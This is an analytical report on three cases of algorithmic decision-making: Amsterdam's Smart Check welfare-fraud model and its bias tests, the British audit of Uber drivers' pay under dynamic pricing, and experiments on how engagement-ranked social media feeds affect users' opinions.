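Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven University of Technology, examined fairness measures for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. According to Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, she concluded that they can show the size of a difference between groups, but not whether the operator has a good reason for it, which groups to compare, or what happens to the people who lose out. Lawyers and people who know the field need to help data scientists answer those questions.

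### Correcting the first model

In the first trial, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

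Officials also tested their caseworkers for bias and found roughly the opposite pattern. Caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The team tried to correct the model by reweighting its training data, making some past cases count more than others. Among cases worth investigating, the team gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western ones. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and features more common among non-Western applicants. The retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

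Reweighting the model substantially increased the difference in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The original model had already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting also widened that gap. The city did not notice the gap for parents because its bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had similarly warned that equal averages for migrants and non-migrants could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain postcodes. The number of such combinations grows quickly as characteristics are added, and many contain too few people to test.

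The city then published its entry in the Algorithm Register, where it claimed that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and is better than staff at identifying cases worth investigating. The entry now lists the algorithm as out of use, but it still contained both claims after an edit in September 2025.

### The live pilot

Sources disagree about when the pilot ran. The city's register entry, apparently written in advance, gives April to July 2023. A later account on Openresearch.amsterdam, a platform for research about the city, gives April to August, and Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. April to August seems most likely, because the two Amsterdam accounts agree on the start and the later one could reflect an extension.

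The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, so it did not reduce investigations, and it was hardly better at finding applications that warranted one. The bias had also changed direction, and the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low because the model had learned from records in which more than half the cases were investigation-worthy. As a rough illustration, suppose 30 out of 1,000 ordinary applications are investigation-worthy. At the table's error rates for Dutch applicants, the model would catch 13 of the 30 and wrongly flag about 250 of the other 970. The pilot's results were probably less extreme, since ordinary applications should look less suspicious than those staff had already picked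 out. The city could have fixed this problem by raising the threshold.

The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have played a part. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women and wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the rate for women would have been 22% higher. An unbiased model would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in six.

Openresearch.amsterdam summarizes the city's final evaluation more favorably, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports is more convincing on performance because it published the counts behind its analysis, but "inconclusive" may well be the better description of the bias results. Comparing the model with caseworkers was difficult because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model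 had fully replaced their screening during the pilot.

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But he accepted that the city could not be certain that it wasn't discriminating. A trial of this size was very unlikely to provide that certainty. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. The city council endorsed the decision in April 2024. The city estimated that Smart Check had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consulting firm Deloitte.

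Screening went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping was also "a decision to go back to the analog process". The city promised a report on human bias in its welfare work, but has postponed it several times. An unfair model is easier to switch off than an unfair office, which can keep operating without anyone having to justify its error rates.

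### The Participation Council's objection

Amsterdam's Participation Council advised the city on work and welfare. It had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and people from organisations that represented them. City staff first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, recalls that the council wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?"

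In response to the council's criticism, the developers reduced the number of variables and removed some that might introduce bias, including age. But the council's members were still not persuaded after two more meetings, and in March 2022 they asked the city to stop the experiment.

They argued that treating characteristics such as year of birth as signs of possible fraud was discriminatory, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. They also wrote that processing everyone's personal data in this way was "disproportionate" because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

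The argument about proportionality would apply even if the model made equally few mistakes about every group, because it would still run a risk analysis on many honest people to find a few dishonest ones. The city had a reasonable reply: caseworkers already read every application, and investigations also find honest mistakes that could leave people in debt. On that view, the 3% figure understates the problem that Smart Check was meant to solve. Whether the benefit justifies the intrusion is a value judgement that more testing could have informed but not settled.

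De Koning doubted that any version of Smart Check would have won the whole council's support. He said there was "too much emotion in that group" about the benefits system and that members were frightened of another scandal. He was probably right that they would not have changed their minds. But their fear was reasonable so soon after the childcare scandal, and their argument about proportionality deserved an answer regardless of how they felt.

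When reporters asked van der Vliet about the bias the city had found among its caseworkers, she said the council had always maintained that the existing process was discriminatory. She and other advocates wanted the city to work instead on benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living, the burden of documenting every change in a recipient's circumstances, and officials' distrust of the people they serve. De Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Like the parents in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, these critics were less interested in improving the prediction than in changing what the authorities did with their money and data.

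### How recipients weigh speed against mistakes

Officials might rely on their own judgment of what benefit recipients would accept instead of asking them. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well people make this judgment in three surveys with 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

The first survey had 987 American participants, about a fifth of whom received welfare. Participants were told that a public servant would take eight weeks to decide a claim, while an AI system would be one to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject 5% to 30% more people. They rated 36 combinations of speed and error on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, and others tried to answer as a member of the other group would.

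On average, people who answered for themselves would accept up to 2.4% more wrongful rejections to get a decision one week sooner. In a British survey of 1,462 people about Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, the figure was 5%. Much of this difference disappears when the time saved is measured as a share of the wait, because the British participants were told that a public servant would take only four weeks. In both surveys, a 1% shorter wait was worth about 0.2% more wrongful rejections. The figure was the same in a third survey, in which 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems.

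These averages don't show how recipients differed from non-recipients. Recipients rated the AI 5.9 points lower than non-recipients in the first survey and 5.7 points lower in the second. In the third, both groups cared about wrongful rejections to a similar degree, but recipients gave speed only about half as much weight as non-recipients did, which is a little surprising because recipients are the ones who have to wait.

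People who did not receive benefits overestimated recipients' willingness to accept AI by 6.4 points in the first survey. In the British survey they overestimated it by 4.2 points, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits in the past, or knowing someone who had, made no detectable difference. British recipients guessed non-recipients' answers to within a point on average. Offering a right of appeal to a human did not significantly change people's preferences about the AI.

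In Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025), Dong criticises policymakers for assuming that "the average opinion represents the reality of all stakeholders". The surveys support that criticism, though a gap of about six points on a 100-point scale is modest, and many individuals will not fit the pattern. The scenarios were also hypothetical and concerned wrongful rejections, whereas Smart Check chose people for investigation. The surveys don't show that most recipients in Amsterdam opposed the model, but they give a reason to ask recipients directly, because well-meaning outsiders seem to overestimate how much automation recipients will accept.

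### Consultation without power

An organisation can consult people without letting them decide. Mona Sloane and colleagues, in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2022), warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses consultation to make its plans look legitimate. Fernando Delgado and colleagues, in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), place projects on a scale from consulting stakeholders to giving them ownership, and find that most current projects are near the consultative end.

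Part of this criticism applies to Amsterdam. The Participation Council could influence which variables went into the model, but not whether the city used it. About a year after the council asked the city to stop, the city was preparing to use the model on real applicants. According to the account on Openresearch.amsterdam, citizen participation played a "crucial role" in the model's development. That is true of the choice of variables, but the city followed the council's main recommendation only after its own pilot had failed.

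The criticism has limits, because the city did not hide the council's refusal and made real changes in response to the members' complaints. The council's opposition also left a public record for other critics to use. Groot Wassink explained his decision by saying that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been hard to justify and that other parties would rightly have criticised him.

This doesn't mean the Participation Council should have had a veto. Its fifteen members can't speak for all of the roughly 35,000 residents who receive welfare, some of whom might have welcomed a check that spared them a debt. Taxpayers have a stake too. The elected city council is the obvious body to weigh these interests, but it had little say either. Its members learned of the project only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green Party member, said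 they were "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

For most of the project, the people who would bear the risk could only advise, and the city council, which residents had elected to make such choices, did not know about it. The city council could give its view only in April 2024, after the pilot had ended. The city had already discontinued the Participation Council earlier that year.

### The rights assessment in the EU AI Act

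European law will soon require other public bodies to take some of the steps that Amsterdam took voluntarily. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, they will have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before deploying most systems the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, so it would probably cover a model like Smart Check.

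The assessment must describe how and for how long the public body will use the system, which groups it is likely to affect, what harm they could suffer and how staff will oversee the system. The body must also explain what it will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain, and it must notify the national authority that supervises the market for AI systems.

This duty was due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the new date for systems of this kind as 2 December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use by then may have until 2 August 2030, the deadline given in Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which was written before the proposal was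 adopted.

The amendments also make the assessment easier to complete. A public body can refer to relevant parts of the data protection assessment it has already done, and the EU's AI Office will provide a questionnaire. These changes should help small councils without specialists, but they may encourage officials to treat the assessment as a form to fill in. IJmker had a similar worry about Smart Check's many protocols. She said that questions such as what counts as bias, or when profiling is justified, are political and ethical, and "that's something you cannot put into a checkbox."

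Another change allows public bodies to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could make tests like Amsterdam's more informative, though people who distrust a welfare office may not want it to hold more data about them.

The new duty probably would not have changed what happened in Amsterdam. The city had already completed a human rights assessment, a data protection assessment and an ethical review. The European Commission's *Recital 96* suggests that public bodies could involve representatives of affected people, but Article 27 doesn't require this and gives those representatives no right to refuse. A city in the same position could still start the pilot after recording its advisers' objections, describing its safeguards and notifying the authority.

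## Uber's pricing and pay algorithm

Amsterdam consulted benefit recipients about its model, but Uber's drivers in Britain complained that they had no say when the company changed how it paid them in 2023. One said they had accepted the change because "we do not have any other option". In *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with drivers to find out how the change had affected their pay, using records that the law required Uber to hand over.

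### From one price to two

Uber sets both the passenger's fare and the driver's pay. In its early years in Britain, the fare depended on a trip's distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed commission of 20%, later 25%. In February 2023 it announced dynamic pricing in London, and drivers' accounts suggest that the system covered the whole country by the summer. Software now calculates the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, using the time, the pick-up and drop-off points, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors that Uber doesn't disclose.

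Under the fixed commission, drivers automatically earned more when passengers paid more, but that is no longer guaranteed. Drivers can't see the fare in the app, and Uber forbids them from asking passengers about it.

Passengers and drivers are both direct stakeholders, and Uber is the operator. A trip's benefits can shift between the three. For example, if a passenger would pay up to £26 and a driver would accept as little as £12, the trip creates £14 of gains to divide, before subtracting Uber's other costs.

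| Hypothetical trip | Fare | Driver's pay | Passenger's gain | Driver's gain | Uber's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 25% commission | £20 | £15 | £6 | £3 | £5 |
| Same fare, lower pay | £20 | £13 | £6 | £1 | £7 |
| Higher fare, lower pay | £25 | £13 | £1 | £1 | £12 |

The passenger and the driver accept the trip in all three rows, so a model that predicted they would accept would be right each time. Its accuracy would not show that their combined gain falls from £9 to £2. Better predictions could even leave drivers worse off, because a company that knows the lowest pay a driver will accept has no need to offer more.

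Whether Uber uses its predictions this way is disputed. Its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors in 2024 that the focus was on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". But the company denies that it personalises fares, according to San Francisco Public Press's *Drivers protest Uber's black box fare system*.

### An audit through data access rights

European and British data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, used this right on behalf of 258 Uber drivers. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files for each driver. In total, the files covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

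These records came from Uber's own systems, which outside auditors rarely see. No trip number connected a fare to the driver's payment, so the researchers matched the two by timestamp. From February 2022 until dynamic pricing arrived a year later, the fare field contained something else, so nobody can calculate from these files what share Uber took during that year.

The researchers worked with Worker Info Exchange for two years, regularly in its office, and showed early graphs to a group of 15 drivers, whose questions shaped the measures. One driver had received £32 of the £64 his passenger paid, and others also suspected that Uber was taking more than 25%. Several thought they were waiting longer for jobs because Uber had recruited too many drivers. Drivers also disagreed with the company about which hours count as work.

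### Whose hours count

In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available for a trip, but Uber pays them only for the time between accepting a job and dropping off the passenger. Binns and colleagues calculated hourly pay using both definitions of working time, before costs such as fuel and insurance. Drivers called the graph based on the tribunal's definition "the real line".

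| Average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribunal's definition of working time | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Uber's definition | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough estimate of the share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs: 60% before the change and 53% after it. If that share had stayed at 60%, pay on the tribunal's definition would also have fallen by only about 3%. Most of the loss therefore came from extra waiting, which Uber's definition leaves out. The records show that waiting time rose by more than an hour a week after 2022. In most months since 2023, drivers have spent longer waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

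Idle drivers cost Uber very little and help passengers get a car quickly. The drivers lose time and fuel, and other road users, who are indirect stakeholders, get more traffic and pollution. A company that measures pay only during jobs has no reason to notice these effects. The tribunal's definition also has a weakness, because a driver recorded as waiting by Uber may be earning money through a rival app.

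### A stable average and a larger cut

After the change, drivers still received 75% of the fare on average, as they had under the 25% commission, but the median fell to 71%, and only 46% of drivers averaged 75% or more. Uber kept over half the fare on some trips and paid the driver more than the passenger had paid on others. The University of Oxford's *Uber's algorithmic pricing leaves drivers and passengers worse off* (2025) reported that the commission had risen from about 25% to 29%, without explaining that 29% was the median and that the mean had not changed.

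The mean is also a poor guide to where the money goes, because Uber took a larger percentage of higher fares. Here are five invented trips with the same mean and median as in the study:

| Fare | Driver's share | Driver's pay | Uber's cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30 | 60% | £18.00 | £12.00 |
| £20 | 65% | £13.00 | £7.00 |
| £15 | 71% | £10.65 | £4.35 |
| £12 | 79% | £9.48 | £2.52 |
| £8 | 100% | £8.00 | £0.00 |
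| **£85 in total** | **75% on average** | **£59.13** | **£25.87** |

Uber's cut averages 25% per trip, but it keeps 30% of the total that passengers pay. In the real data, drivers also earned less per minute on trips where passengers paid more per minute.

Binns and colleagues estimate that Uber's surplus (the fare minus the driver's pay) rose by 38% per hour of driving, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. This increase probably overstates the effect of dynamic pricing. The researchers don't mention adjusting these figures for inflation, and UK prices rose by roughly a fifth between the two periods. The earlier period also includes 2020, when they say the commission was still 20%.

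### Inequality and predictability

Binns and colleagues had records for 114 drivers covering the year before and the year after the change. Hourly pay fell for 93 of these drivers and rose for 21, and their average fell 8%, from £18.52 to £17.07. The researchers describe this fall as larger than the one in the whole sample, but that one was 14%, so they may have treated inflation differently in the two calculations.

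They also show that the winners and losers had similar pay beforehand, and that their pay then diverged. This is weaker evidence of growing inequality than it looks, because if drivers are grouped by whether their pay later rose or fell, the groups' pay will diverge anyway. Neither experience nor hours worked explained who gained. Drivers who did at least as well as before tended to accept slightly more of the jobs they were offered.

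The study provides little evidence about inequality between men and women, since only 4% of the drivers, about ten people, were women. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, describes a later report in which a driver called Zara says she gets "the lowest fares" during the day, when she feels safe to work. Night shifts pay more, but many women avoid them.

To test whether pay had become harder to predict, the team trained models on one year's trips and used them to predict pay in another. They scored the models by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips. The researchers conclude that drivers' knowledge of what a trip should pay may no longer have helped them.

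Their full results don't fit that conclusion well. A model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 for 2023 and 0.83 for 2024, and one trained on trips from 2019 also scored 0.83 for 2024. If pay had stopped following the old patterns, these models should have failed too. A score as extreme as −54 suggests that something unusual in the 2022 records made the model fail, possibly related to the changes Uber made to its data that year.

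Models trained and tested on trips from the same year scored 0.86 in both 2022 and 2023. So anyone with enough recent data could predict pay as accurately as before, while drivers' hourly pay fell. An individual driver doesn't have that data and may have found the new system much more confusing than these scores suggest.

### Other explanations for the fall

Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay, waiting or predictability. They had no comparison group of drivers who stayed on the old system, and passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period. One driver in the group session spoke of "10,000 new drivers on the road". If that many people joined, waiting times, which account for most of the loss in hourly pay, could have risen under any pricing method.

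The starting date is uncertain too. According to Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Uber began fixing prices in advance in 2020 and made its UK commission variable in 2022. If so, the study's "before" year already included part of the change.

The 258 volunteers are a tiny fraction of Britain's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers, and people with grievances were probably more likely to sign up. The volunteers were also somewhat younger than private-hire drivers in general. The researchers adjusted for inflation with the Retail Prices Index, which usually runs higher than the official consumer measure, so the 3% fall on Uber's definition might nearly disappear with a different index.

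The findings about how fares are divided are firmer because they depend much less on a comparison with earlier years. Uber's cut varied widely from trip to trip and was higher on expensive trips. A biased sample could distort the exact figures, but an excess of unhappy volunteers seems unlikely to have produced that pattern.

Passengers had no comparable role in choosing the measures. Binns and colleagues conclude that passengers now pay more, but do not report average fares before and after the change. They also warn that improving drivers' pay could raise fares, and that reducing the oversupply of drivers could leave some of them without work.

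### Uber's reply

Uber said it did "not recognise the figures" and called some of the claims "totally false", according to BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*. It said that drivers see what a trip will pay before they accept it, and that its average weekly percentage had been stable for several years. The study's unchanged mean supports the claim of stability, but the five trips show that Uber can take a larger share of the money while its average percentage stays the same.

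Uber also said that UK drivers took home more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from a year earlier (TaxiPoint, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study*, 2025). Total earnings can rise because more people are driving, even if each earns less per hour.

Around the end of 2024 Uber began showing drivers its average cut each week, but not its cut of each trip. It calculates this figure differently from the researchers. Suppose a trip is priced at £20, the passenger has a £2 discount and the driver gets £14. Binns and colleagues would count £6 as Uber's cut, because Uber chose to give the discount, while Uber would count £4. Uber also deducts charges paid to third parties. This is a reasonable way to work out what the company earns, but drivers can't use a weekly average to check whether they get a smaller share of expensive trips. Uber could settle much of the argument by publishing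 anonymised records of fares and pay for every trip.

### Evidence from the United States

American researchers have collected similar data by asking drivers to share their accounts. *FairFare* (Calacci and Rao, 2025) describes a tool built with a Colorado drivers' union to estimate the companies' share of fares. The tool collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Organisers said the tool helped them influence and pass a state law, Senate Bill 24-75. According to Binns and colleagues, the law requires platforms to tell drivers the fare, distance and direction of a ride before they accept it.

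*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala, 2026), a preliminary draft, is a larger study than the British one and, unlike it, has a comparison group. It uses data that the Workers' Algorithm Observatory collected on 1.91 million trips by 647 drivers. In 2022, Uber moved 31 of the 46 states in the data to algorithmic pay in two stages, while the other 15 kept fixed rates per mile and minute. Kala compared how pay changed in the two groups.

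Algorithmic pay reduced drivers' basic pay by roughly $1 a trip (estimates range from $0.69 to $1.27), but the average effect is not statistically significant in the main regressions. Unlike in Britain, waiting times between trips fell by 1.68 minutes and fares fell by $2.88.

Drivers lose 6% per trip but only 1% per hour, although they spend more of each hour driving. The average trip in the sample took 16.2 minutes, followed a 17.4-minute wait and paid $16.22, or about $28.90 an hour. Taking $1 off the pay and 1.68 minutes off the wait gives about $28.60. Fares fell by nearly $2 a trip more than drivers' pay did, so passengers seem to have gained most, though Uber could still have come out ahead by selling more rides.

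Kala also found that drivers who rejected fewer offers lost more. For a typical driver, a rejection rate ten percentage points lower meant losing about $14 more a month. Kala argues that Uber's algorithm learns from these decisions how little each driver will accept. A simpler explanation is that the same reform, which let drivers see the pay and destination before accepting, may have helped choosier drivers pick well-paid trips. It is hard to tell these explanations apart because the data don't include rejected offers. In Britain, by contrast, drivers who accepted more offers did slightly better.

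Both studies find that drivers receive a smaller share of the fare on trips that cost passengers more per minute. Their findings on waiting and fares differ, perhaps because the markets differ, or because Kala could subtract changes that affected all states and Binns and colleagues could not.

Other American evidence is less reliable. Campaign groups surveyed 2,552 drivers recruited through Facebook advertisements, and 72% said it was harder to earn the same money than it had been a year before. Uber objected that the sample was unrepresentative and took too little account of part-time drivers, according to San Francisco Public Press. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School estimated that Uber's share of fares had reached 40% by late 2023, a figure Uber calls "wildly and historically misleading". Consumer Reports compared the prices different people saw for the same rides on 30 routes and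 found a median gap of 42.4% between the highest and lowest price groups.

### Courts and regulators

European authorities have so far punished Uber for how it handles drivers' data, but not for how it sets their pay. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined it €824,990,000 for suspending drivers' accounts, with no human involved, over suspected fraud or low ratings. Some of the suspensions for low ratings were permanent. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, traces the case to a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly and €290 million in 2024 for sending their data outside the European Union.

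Drivers have had mixed results in court. An Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to explain automated dismissals, as ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* reports. But in January 2026 Amsterdam's appeal court declined to treat all Dutch Uber drivers as employees, according to Eurofound's *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

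In September 2026, Worker Info Exchange International sued Uber in Amsterdam on behalf of drivers in seven countries, in the first large legal challenge to the pay system itself. It argues that Uber sets pay and allocates work through automated decisions that break Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts such decisions when they significantly affect people. It also objects to Uber's use of drivers' data to train its software. Uber "categorically" rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026).

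The claimants commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate drivers' losses, which TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* reports as £5,300 a year for affected drivers in Britain and €7,500 in the Netherlands. The British estimate implies a real fall of £3.44 an hour, close to the £3.14 in the Oxford study. But the two are not fully independent, because Worker Info Exchange was the Oxford researchers' partner and its international arm is bringing the claim. The litigation funder Innsworth is paying for the case, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *Innsworth funds landmark European challenge to Uber’s algorithmic pay systems*.

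The claimants want compensation and an order to stop the alleged harm. Article 22 governs how a company makes decisions about people, not what share of a fare a driver should get. If the drivers win on that ground alone, Uber might be able to comply by giving its staff a real role in setting pay, without raising the drivers' share.

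## Ranking of social media feeds

Uber drivers can compare their pay with the hours they work, but social media users have no similar record of how their feeds harm or benefit them. Platforms have mostly ranked posts by how much they expect people to interact with them. Several research teams have therefore altered people's feeds and measured the effects on their opinions, moods and time online.

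### How engagement ranking works

Facebook, TikTok, X (called Twitter until July 2023) and similar platforms have far more posts to show than anyone could read, so software puts them in order. Most platforms use *engagement ranking*. A model predicts how likely the user is to click on each post, reply to it, watch it to the end and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top:

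score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Each p is the probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is that kind's weight. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's model predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

Suppose a company weights a like at 1, a reply at 10 and a two-minute stay at 5, and has two posts to rank for one reader.

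| Hypothetical post | Like | Reply | Two-minute stay | Score | Does the reader want to see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A friend's account of moving house | 20% | 2% | 5% | 0.65 | Yes |
| A stranger's insult to people who vote as the reader does | 2% | 8% | 15% | 1.57 | No |

The insult ranks first even though the predictions may be accurate. If they are, the reader would reply to about eight in every hundred such insults, perhaps to argue, and checking the model against recorded behaviour would reveal no error. Better predictions would only put the insult first more reliably. The weights matter more, because if the company counted all three actions equally, the friend's post would win by 0.27 to 0.25 with no change to the model.

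Engagement ranking relies on *revealed preferences*, which are inferred from what people click, watch or buy. These often differ from *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want when asked. One explanation from psychology is that people think quickly and automatically when they scroll, but more slowly and reflectively when they answer questions.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) reports interviews with 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. The participants blamed the platforms for putting engagement ahead of quality. The researchers excluded four people whose behaviour matched their stated wishes, so the interviews cannot show how common the gap is.

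### What Twitter's users thought of their feeds

Milli and colleagues measured the gap by auditing Twitter without the company's help. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. For comparison, the researchers gathered a *chronological* feed, the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order. Someone who follows angry people will see angry tweets in either feed, so a difference between the feeds should come from the ranking.

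The results are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means that a typical tweet in the engagement feed is angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological feed.

| Engagement feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
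| Hostility to political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own tests found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than without it, so the ranking worked by the company's measure. It was also slightly better than the chronological feed at showing people tweets they wanted, and it made readers a little happier as well as angrier. But it did worse on politics, where it picked tweets that people valued less than those in the chronological feed.

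One remedy is to rank by stated preference. Milli and colleagues simulated this by keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of about twenty. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. Tweets attacking the reader's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by stated preference may therefore leave people hearing mostly from those who agree with them.

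Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite on Facebook for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference showed people less from their own group. People may endorse their political loyalty on reflection but be embarrassed by a racial bias in what they click.

The simulation had only twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had already selected about half of them, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side.

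### Turning X's ranking on and off

Comparing an engagement feed with a chronological one assumes that the ranking doesn't affect whom people follow. Milli and colleagues suspected that over time it does, and *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence of this.

In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed, which was the default, and a chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned American users to one or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the chronological feed before the experiment, so it switched the algorithm on for some people and off for others.

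| After seven weeks | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched it on | Algorithmic users who stayed | Algorithmic users who switched it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Thought criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
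| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people's opinions to the right, roughly to where its long-standing users already were. Switching it off did not move opinions back. Switching it on also increased engagement by 0.14 SD, so a company that looked only at engagement would have counted the change as a success.

The last row of the table may explain why the effect lasted. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer than half as many by news organisations. Some users began to follow the conservative activists they came across, and anyone who follows an activist keeps seeing that activist's posts after turning the algorithm off. The chronological feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts.

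Another possible explanation is that people who had actively chosen the chronological feed differ from those who kept the default, and react more strongly to a change. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and other characteristics, but could not rule out differences in personality.

They also can't say why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. They note that such effects depend on a platform's owner. Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, but an earlier study had found that its first ranking algorithm, introduced in 2016, already favoured right-wing content. A shift to the left would raise the same problem, which is that users chose a feed and got a change in their politics that they hadn't asked for.

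Neither switch affected *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

### Five alternative rankings

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tried to reduce that gap. They chose three new rankings through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. They then tested the rankings against a control group in a six-month study of 9,386 Americans around the 2024 presidential election, using a browser extension to apply them to Facebook, Reddit and X feeds.

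| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Swapped political posts for ones that defy expectations of each party | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Swapped political posts for ones both parties' voters should find valuable | Not significant |
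| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044 SD |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 SD. The gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, which Stray and colleagues point out reversed about two and a half years of the long-term rise in the United States. The effect is still very small, enough to move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 49th. Part of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party. Trust in other people rose slightly, but well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not detectably change.

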